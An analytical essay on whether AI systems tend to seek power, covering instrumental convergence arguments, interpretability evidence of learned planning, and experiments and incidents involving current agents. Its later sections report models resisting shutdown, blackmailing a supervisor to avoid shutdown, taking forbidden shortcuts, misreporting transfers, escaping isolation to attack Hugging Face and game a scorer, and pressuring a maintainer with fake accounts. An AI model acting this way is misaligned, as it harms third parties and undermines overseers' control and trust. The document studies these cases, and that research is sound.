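Gallow's model supports preserving desires more clearly than any other item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their desires.

Suppose that at noon an agent gives up its goal of making paperclips. Until then, it can do everything the goal requires. Afterward, it makes no paperclips, but it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. The agent is therefore never instrumentally irrational. This is true even if an agent that keeps a goal is usually more likely to achieve it.

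One might object that a peaceful person would refuse a pill that made them want to kill. Southan and colleagues can reply that someone who believes killing is wrong may have a moral reason to refuse. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts, so it can't use such reasons to explain why agents preserve their goals.

A more serious objection is that an agent may judge the whole future by its present goals. If the paperclip maker considers at 11 a.m. whether to change its goal at noon, it can predict that changing would lead to fewer paperclips. If it wants to maximize the total ever made, it will keep the goal, other things being equal. Gallow's agents choose this way, which is why they tend to preserve their desires. The timing problem is more convincing for an agent whose goal lapses, or for one that cares only about the present moment. Goal preservation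 therefore depends on a particular kind of coherence, in which an agent's current preferences cover what happens after those preferences might change.

### How much power, and at what cost

An agent can prefer more power to less and still be harmless. Thorstad argues that the power-seeking argument therefore needs *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue things like resources so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Goal Pursuit, the weaker claim that many agents will pursue such things, is not enough.

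Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, and like most people, he finds ruling the world unappealing. Money and power would be useful to him in all three cases, but the harm to other people differs greatly. The agents in the server example also differed in how much risk they would accept for the same rights. So even if we know that an agent would prefer to have power when getting it involves no harm or risk, we know little about what it would do to get it.

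Proponents can answer that Thorstad leaves banks alone because of his other values, which an AI system might not share. The argument therefore usually includes the premise that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly take over the world to make them drink more. A catastrophe would require an agent that gave far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or one that valued some other goal enough to outweigh that harm.

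There are several reasons to worry that training could produce such an agent. Developers often reward something that only roughly matches what they want. For example, one system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its developers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead. A system may also learn a goal that differs from its reward, as the CoinRun agent apparently did. And an agent with a harmful goal would have a reason to hide it from its developers.

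Thorstad thinks such mistakes are less likely in systems that understand human instructions. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. This is some evidence that a capable model would not misread the instruction so badly, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do, since a system can give the right moral answer without acting on it. For instance, the models that wrote competition entries worked no harder for the outcomes they said they preferred.

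Tarsney offers proponents another answer, that power-seeking doesn't have to be very likely to be worrying. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough. But that figure has to apply to the kind of power-seeking that threatens people, not just to a preference for keeping options open. Tarsney says it would be most useful to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and a lot to lose by failing. Calculating this requires assumptions about both the agent's goals and its situation.

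It also matters whether an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and won't give way.

Even for a perfectly coherent agent, then, the argument for catastrophe requires several further premises:

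- The agent's goals give it more to gain from extreme power than from moderate power, within the period it cares about.
- It has a realistic opportunity to get that power and knows it.
- By its own standards, the expected gain outweighs the costs and risks, including any harm to people that it cares about.
- Getting or using that power would disempower people.
- Developers do not remove the tendency before they release the agent, and nobody stops it afterwards.

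## Whether internal optimization is required

A perfectly coherent agent makes the choices that suit its goals, however it arrives at them. One way a real system can arrive at them is internal optimization, a search for actions that lead to favored outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that works this way a *mesa-optimizer*. The *base optimizer* is the training algorithm, which searches through possible networks for one that scores well in training.

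### Search, world models and preferences

A *world model* lets a system predict what will follow from an action. A mesa-optimizer that plans needs one, but a system can have a world model without optimizing anything. A program that forecasts the load on the company's servers may accurately predict the effect of adding a machine, but it doesn't choose whether to add one. People also use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can refer to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model of the world. Having a world model in this loose sense is no evidence that a system performs search.

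A system can also search without having stable preferences. A route planner searches for a route to whatever town the driver enters, but it has no preference among towns that lasts from one trip to the next.

### Means of power that never arose in training

Suppose that after the server agent's training ends, the company's cloud provider introduces a token that lets its holder rent machines without approval. Training cannot have rewarded the agent for using this token, because the token did not exist yet. If the agent takes the token because extra machines would reduce downtime, it must have worked out that the token would be useful from what it knows about the server and the provider. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that a mesa-optimizer can adjust its actions to a new situation immediately, whereas the base optimizer can only change the network afterwards.

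They also use this point to explain why training might produce mesa-optimizers. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a network that searches. But if a system faces many situations that each require a different policy, training has to divide its optimization among all of them, while a system that searches can apply all of its optimization to the current situation.

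Hubinger and colleagues express this in a toy model. Training has a total of P units of optimization to spend on N different situations. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x units of its own searching in each situation. The rest goes into tuning the network's fixed responses. The total optimization applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 499.5 units from tuning and 1 from search. With 40 situations, the best choice is x = 20, which gives 15 units from tuning and 20 from search. Varied environments therefore favor search in this model.

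Training can also discourage internal optimization. Search takes time, so training that rewards fast answers favors stored responses. Training usually improves a network through small changes, and a search algorithm may be of little use until much of it is in place.

Search is easier to infer when an agent gains power by combining familiar steps in an unfamiliar way, or by using something unlike anything it learned to collect. The token, however, resembles a password, so an agent with a habit of collecting passwords might pick it up without planning. A language model has also read about many of the ways people have gained power, and might copy one of them.

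Turner came to connect the theorems about optimal policies with internal planning too. Ngo had objected that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and compared optimal policies in table form to a cheat sheet, which gives the right answers without the skill normally needed to find them. Ngo also argued that instrumental convergence is about how a trained system achieves the goals it has learned, not how it increases reward. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies. In Turner's revised view, the theorems are informative about internal utility functions over an "internal planning ontology" (the things a system distinguishes when it plans) rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

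On this reading, the theorems' states are outcomes that the system represents, and their rewards are the values the system gives those outcomes. This helps with the problem of the action log, because the log makes no difference if the server agent's plans distinguish only between conditions of the server. But the theorems then apply only to systems that plan, and the mathematics contains no such restriction. We would also have to know which outcomes the system represents and whether it considers plans for gaining power. Carlsmith's electrical-grid system, for example, doesn't consider such plans. Thorstad's objection to counting also still applies, because some internal utility functions may be much more likely than others.

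### Power-seeking without search

A system can seek power without predicting that power will help. Training may have rewarded the behavior directly, as it did for an agent trained by Langosco and colleagues, which kept collecting keys it no longer needed.

A language model might also copy the behavior from human text, such as engineers' habit of logging in as administrators. But copying doesn't rule out internal optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting what people will do may require a process similar to human judgment, including motives for choosing one thing over another. A model that learned to imitate planners well enough might become a planner itself.

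Selection could also cause power-seeking. Ngo suggests that evolution gave people useful short-term drives, including a drive toward power itself, so it is hard to tell how much of our pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead. It was enough for many people to make slightly better tools or explore slightly further.

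Something similar could happen to server agents. Suppose 100 companies run slightly different versions, and every year they all switch to the versions with the least downtime. If versions that habitually use administrator accounts repair faults a little faster, those versions will spread, even if none of them can predict that the extra access will help.

Internal optimization is therefore not required for power-seeking as such. These cases preserve part of the instrumental convergence thesis. If power helps with many tasks, training or selection on any of those tasks may favor behavior that gains power, so systems with different training objectives could acquire similar habits. The usefulness of power explains these habits through its effect on training, without the agent itself responding to that usefulness.

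This gives a weaker prediction than Bostrom's argument does, because we have to know which forms of power were useful and not penalized in the system's history.

### What a planner and a habit would do differently

Suppose the server agent has been making repairs with administrator rights, and the company then gives it a tool that does the same repairs faster with restricted rights. An agent that used the wider rights only because they helped will switch to the tool, while an agent acting from habit will keep logging in as administrator. If the provider then introduces its new token, a planner that needs more machines will take it, but an agent that has only the old habit will ignore it.

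A planner can also value power for its own sake. Evolution may have made people somewhat like this by giving them a drive toward power and the intelligence to find new ways of satisfying it. Such a planner would behave like an agent acting from habit in the first test and like an ordinary planner in the second.

| Source of power-seeking | When power stops being useful | When a new means of power appears |
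|---|---|---|
| Planning toward another goal | Stops seeking it | Takes it if it helps |
| Planning toward power as a final goal | Continues | Takes it |
| Habit | Continues | Ignores it, unless it resembles a familiar means |

The tests are harder to apply than the table suggests. A planner might keep its administrator rights in case it needs them later, so keeping them must have a drawback, and the planner must know that they have stopped being useful. A habit can also depend on a cue. If the agent learned to log in as administrator only after a certain error message, it will stop when the messages stop, just as a planner would. Experimenters therefore need to leave the familiar cues in place when they vary how useful power is.

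An agent that plans can be more dangerous than one that acts from habit, because it may find a way around an operator who tries to stop it. But a habit can still do harm, and it may persist even where it serves no goal.

### An agent that learned to plan in Sokoban

Some researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks instead of inferring it from behavior. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model or planning algorithm.

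Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes that used the activations did much better than probes that used only the board, which suggests that the network itself had computed its future moves.

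Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plans they decoded matched its later moves more closely.

They then tested whether the agent acted on these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the agent's activations to represent the squares on the short route as ones it would never enter and the first step of the long route as part of its plan. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns. A similar change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

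This is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it is mostly examples in which a path changed for the better.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They identified 59 channels in the network's memory that store planned moves. Erasing what these channels had retained from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share solved by 41.3%.

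The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. The network uses them to extend a path one square at a time. If the path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another path can replace it. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They also found a small difference between the network's training objective and what it learned to value. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the signals the network uses to choose between paths don't reflect a path's length. It usually takes the shorter path because it finishes building that one first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take a longer one.

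This network builds alternatives and chooses between them, but one could dispute whether it represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, because its preference for short paths comes from how quickly paths grow. Its model covers only boxes, walls and targets, so like AlphaGo it cannot plan to gain power outside its game. The experiments show that training can produce internal planning without anyone designing it, but not that the planning extends to the wider world.

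### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search algorithm. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not.

Their main method was *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations in one run with activations from another. For each puzzle, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. If the network looks ahead, its choice of a player's first move should depend on the square where that player's second move, after the opponent's reply, will end.

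Replacing the activations for that square cut the odds of the correct first move as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 13% would. On the logarithmic scale that Jenner and colleagues used, this effect was more than three times that of any square not directly involved in the first move or the alteration. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network considers future moves, but internal optimization also requires it to compare alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

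Even when look-ahead finds the best move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. They selected 8,648 of these puzzles and found in them the same signs of look-ahead as in puzzles the network solved. In 97.0% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

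The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, but the network played a quiet move in 68.3% of them. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted its activations to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

One network can therefore contain both a planner and something like a habit, and the habit may determine what the system does. The server agent's search might find a plan that uses the administrator's password, only for a trained tendency toward caution to block it. The agent could also take the password out of habit, even after its search has found a better repair. Evidence of planning inside a system is thus not enough to predict its behavior, because we also need to know how much the planning influences the final choice.

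### Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it plans ahead, it should sometimes choose an earlier word to suit a later one. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line determines how the second should end.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line that ended with "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed activations that represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model ended the second line with other words, such as "habit", much more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

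Maar and colleagues tried a simpler test on 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among such models.

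In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition of planning, under which a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that fit. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that expects to write "accountant" should first write "an". Among the five models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing its representation of the planned word made it choose "an" less often.

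The same models showed little planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the models' representation of the rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. The models had apparently stored a rhyme for later without choosing words that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare in these models and that models learn to plan for some tasks but not others.

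Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what models represent with what they use. They tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models kept using the last word of the first line.

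This may explain part of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues, who often changed activations at that last word. Changing them there could alter the rhyme a model later looks up, even if the model hasn't planned how to reach that rhyme. But Maar and colleagues have other evidence of preparation. When they removed the last word of a second line and asked models to supply it without seeing the first line, every model produced the original type of rhyme more often than chance.

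Choosing a rhyme is also far simpler than planning to gain control of a server, and the models in these studies are much less capable than some that now exist. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the type of training may matter too. A model that learns by predicting existing text always sees the correct earlier words, even when it would have chosen the wrong ones itself. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own choices, so it may create more pressure to plan.

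These experiments look for planning that a model doesn't write down, but an agent can also plan in its written reasoning. If the server agent lists three repairs, predicts the result of each and then carries out the best one, the agent as a whole has searched, even if the network did not search while producing any one token. This is true only if the written comparison determines the choice. It may not, since Maar and colleagues note that models sometimes write reasoning to justify an answer that the prompt has already biased them toward.

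### From competence to a world model

Most of these studies required access to a network's activations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves something about an agent's internal knowledge from its competence alone. The agent in the paper receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

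The agent does not have to be perfect. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability q, the agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is its maximum failure rate. This must hold for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of the probability P that any given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

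√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a restart command repairs a certain fault 70% of the time, and we want to learn that rate only by observing the server agent's choices. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can open the log first, in which case it succeeds if at most k of the next 100 restarts work, or it can check the disk first, in which case it succeeds if more than k of them work.

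The agent's first action shows which bet it has taken. If k is 50, a competent agent checks the disk, because more than 50 restarts will probably work. If k is 90, it opens the log. We repeat the question with different values of k and find that a perfect agent switches at 70, so the command must work about 70% of the time. These goals have a depth of 201, and the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.046. If the agent achieved its goals only half as often as the best policy, the maximum error would be about 0.065.

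The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to environments that the agent only partly observes. Cifuentes also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

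The theorem shows that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain accurate information about what its actions do. This supports the informal argument's premise that a capable system can recognize when power would help. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model of the environment is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective.

But they also say the theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. A vast table listing a good action for every goal and history would pass the test, because we could extract the same probabilities by looking up its answers. No practical training process could fill in such a table for the real world, so search remains a plausible explanation of broad competence.

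The theorem also doesn't determine the agent's final goals. The agent is highly retargetable because it pursues whatever goal it receives, but the theorem doesn't imply anything about what it would pursue without instructions. For example, a server agent could know exactly what the administrator's password does and use it only when a task requires it.

The theorem does not cover some of the knowledge most relevant to power. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown. It also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose a command grants administrator rights once in 1,000 attempts. For a perfect agent and goals of depth 201, the maximum error in that probability is about 0.003, three times the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning that the command ever works.

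## What current AI agents show

Researchers have tested whether AI agents seek power by giving them chances to gain money, access or running time. They have also investigated incidents in which agents took these without permission. Every model involved had a training objective, so having one can't by itself explain why some took the chance and others didn't. Evidence about the other two senses of agency has to come from what changes an agent's behavior. An agent that seeks power as a means to something else should stop when power no longer helps, while one acting from habit may continue.

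### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems, which each model requested one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would run a script that shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) recounts that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown and went on to later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

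When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt said to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, the models stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told the reason for the shutdown, which was that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

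The models did not resist more when they learned that they would be wiped, as a model that valued its own survival should have, so a strong final goal of survival is a poor explanation for their behavior. More likely, they were trying to do what the user most wanted, which they took to be finishing the problems. If so, they avoided shutdown as a means to a goal that came from the prompt, and clearer instructions changed that goal. The experiments don't show whether the models predicted how the script would affect their task or had learned in training to remove anything that interrupts a task.

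This may not explain Grok 4's resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda published their results in July 2025, two months before the paper by Schlatter and colleagues. The model also kept resisting after the prompt addressed the most obvious conflict between the instructions.

In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Claude 4 had to combine two facts to make this threat, which suggests planning. But blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot, and a model that has read many such stories might have just continued this one.

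### A shortcut with and without a use

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid both ambiguous instructions and dramatic stories. They built seven ordinary computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit some analyses before the company switches off the machine it is working on, and the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown. The prompt doesn't suggest the shortcut, but the agent can find it among the files and tools.

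Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. An automatic check of the system's final state determined whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own account. After two manual corrections, the number of runs in which the agent took the shortcut was 86, or 5.1%.

The table gives the number of shortcuts in the 210 runs under each condition. The paper states the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the differences and the total it reports.

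| Condition | Policy on the shortcut | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 |
| Agent is under observation | Forbidden | 6 |
| Vague policy | Unclear | 14 |
| Success is critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | Forbidden | 3 |
| Shortcut is useful | Permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut is useless | Permitted | 1 |
| Official route is blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

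The two conditions in which the policy permits the shortcut are the most informative about agency. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it would help complete the task and once when it wouldn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Respect for rules can't explain this difference, because the policy permits the shortcut in both conditions. A fixed habit of collecting credits or overriding controls can't explain it either, because agents with such a habit would keep taking the shortcut when the extra credits or control had no use. We would expect this result from agents that choose means because those means serve an end.

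The comparison is weaker evidence that the agents predicted the results of their actions, because a habit triggered by a cue could produce the same behavior. An agent that has learned to look for extra credits whenever it sees a shortfall will stop looking if making the shortcut useless also removes the shortfall. The comparison also doesn't show how usefulness affects an agent's willingness to break a rule, because the policy permitted the shortcut in both versions.

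When agents couldn't finish by the official procedure, the number of forbidden shortcuts rose from 4 to 37. Most agents still didn't take one, and they completed only 12% of these tasks. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that its team was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1, facing the same shortfall, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the size of the increase depends on how each task blocks the official route and on whether the agent can get around it.

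Raising the stakes had no comparable effect. Shortcuts were no more common when the prompt called success critical than in the baseline, although an agent that weighed a rule against the value of success should be more willing to break it when success matters more. With only four cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An agent that never trades rules against results would also be unaffected, so this isn't strong evidence of incoherence.

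A review of the 86 cases, carried out largely by other AI models, confirmed that 83 were shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of these, the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it opened a document about the relevant rules before acting. In 78, it explicitly connected the shortcut to its task. These explanations may be unreliable, since some agents misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved". But the order of events doesn't depend on what the agents wrote, and it suggests that the shortcut was usually a fallback.

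The behavior was concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took a shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of all cases. The other eight models together took one in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three tasks accounted for 84.9% of cases: the cloud credits, the machine about to be switched off, and a software update that had to pause for maintenance.

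The other four tasks produced only 13 cases, even though their shortcuts included using a more privileged account, disabling the controls that would end a training run, and hiding notes for future sessions. If the models had a general desire for resources or continuity, we would expect to see it in these tasks too, unless the official routes in these tasks were easier.

In a smaller follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when reporting the problem through an approved channel also counted as completing the task. An agent that wanted the credits for their own sake would have had no reason to report the problem instead. But a reminder not to break policy reduced the number just as much, so the agents may have responded to a clearer rule rather than to a new way of succeeding.

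These results support the idea that current agents sometimes break rules because it helps with an assigned task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that this doesn't establish instrumental convergence, which is about means that are useful for many different final goals. They also found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

### The agents that wanted to know their score

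In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program in a specified way. Some tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

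Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning about or accessing the benchmark's automatic scorer. Interest in task solutions or records of other attempts appeared in 89 transcripts, and broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer; for about 30%, it was to find solutions or records. AI models classified these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the results in detail. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

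The agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer to any task. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed without breaking into anything. Their mistake is good evidence of means-end reasoning, because they used a paper they had just read to predict how the scorer would respond, and then looked for ways to deal with the obstacle they expected.

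Some agents also compared options explicitly. One considered a risky experiment on the scorer, estimated that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its task, and dropped the idea. This is close to internal optimization by the agent as a whole, if the written comparison determined its choice.

Other decisions involved much less thought. Many agents joined whatever project was under way without considering whether it would help with their own task, and often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would be useful. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Imitation or a general inclination to cooperate could explain this as well as a plan could.

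The agents' goal also differed slightly from the task they had been given. They aimed for a passing score, even if they had to trick the scorer to get it, and many wrote that what they were doing was not intended. An agent that aimed only to do what its user asked could have reported that the task was impossible. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. The agents' behavior resembles the reward-seeking motivations that training might produce, which Redwood Research had discussed in January.

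No single ranking of outcomes based on an agent's own score explains everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. They often reasoned that they had little to lose because they expected the scorer to reject their answers. But some also helped when they expected no benefit to themselves, and described this as altruistic. A ranking that also valued other agents' success might fit better, but the investigators did not test whether the same agent would make the same trade-offs elsewhere.

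The incident comes closer than the benchmark to what Bostrom predicted. Agents with different tasks pursued the same general-purpose access, and some sought it because it might be useful to others later. But their tasks all belonged to one benchmark with one scorer, so they had nearly the same goal. The incident shows many agents converging on a means, but it is not evidence that agents with very different final goals would do the same.

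Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few held back. One decided the attack was malicious and refused to take part. Another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to other models. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased OpenAI model, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. So we can't tell whether training gave the model a lasting goal of scoring well or the model adopted that goal because it was taking a test.

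### When evidence of harm changes nothing

In July 2026, AI models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing how well they could solve cybersecurity challenges. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's first report, which counted 19 such actions in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

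In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm. The institute had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Cyber Daily, a security news site, reports that the institute had also set up the challenges incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution.

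During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work so far, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

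After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it went on attacking in every observed run, even with 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody real would be harmed, the evidence should have stopped it. An agent that wanted to complete the challenge and gave little weight to the maintainer's interests would behave as Mythos 5 did, but so would an agent that just continued whatever plan was in its summary. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would have had to change whether the attack could help with the challenge, but the replays changed the evidence about harm instead.

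The explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, so the model's goal was not to complete the challenge regardless of what it was told. But three failures in 25 is a lot for such a clear instruction, and the earlier evidence that an attack was out of scope had made no difference.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suggest that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it concluded the maintainer was simulated because that conclusion let it continue.

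If a model decides to attack and then finds a justification, the justification didn't produce the decision. Another process in the model may have compared the options, but the transcript doesn't reveal it, so written reasoning is limited evidence about internal optimization. In the runs where models attacked, they mentioned possible real-world harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

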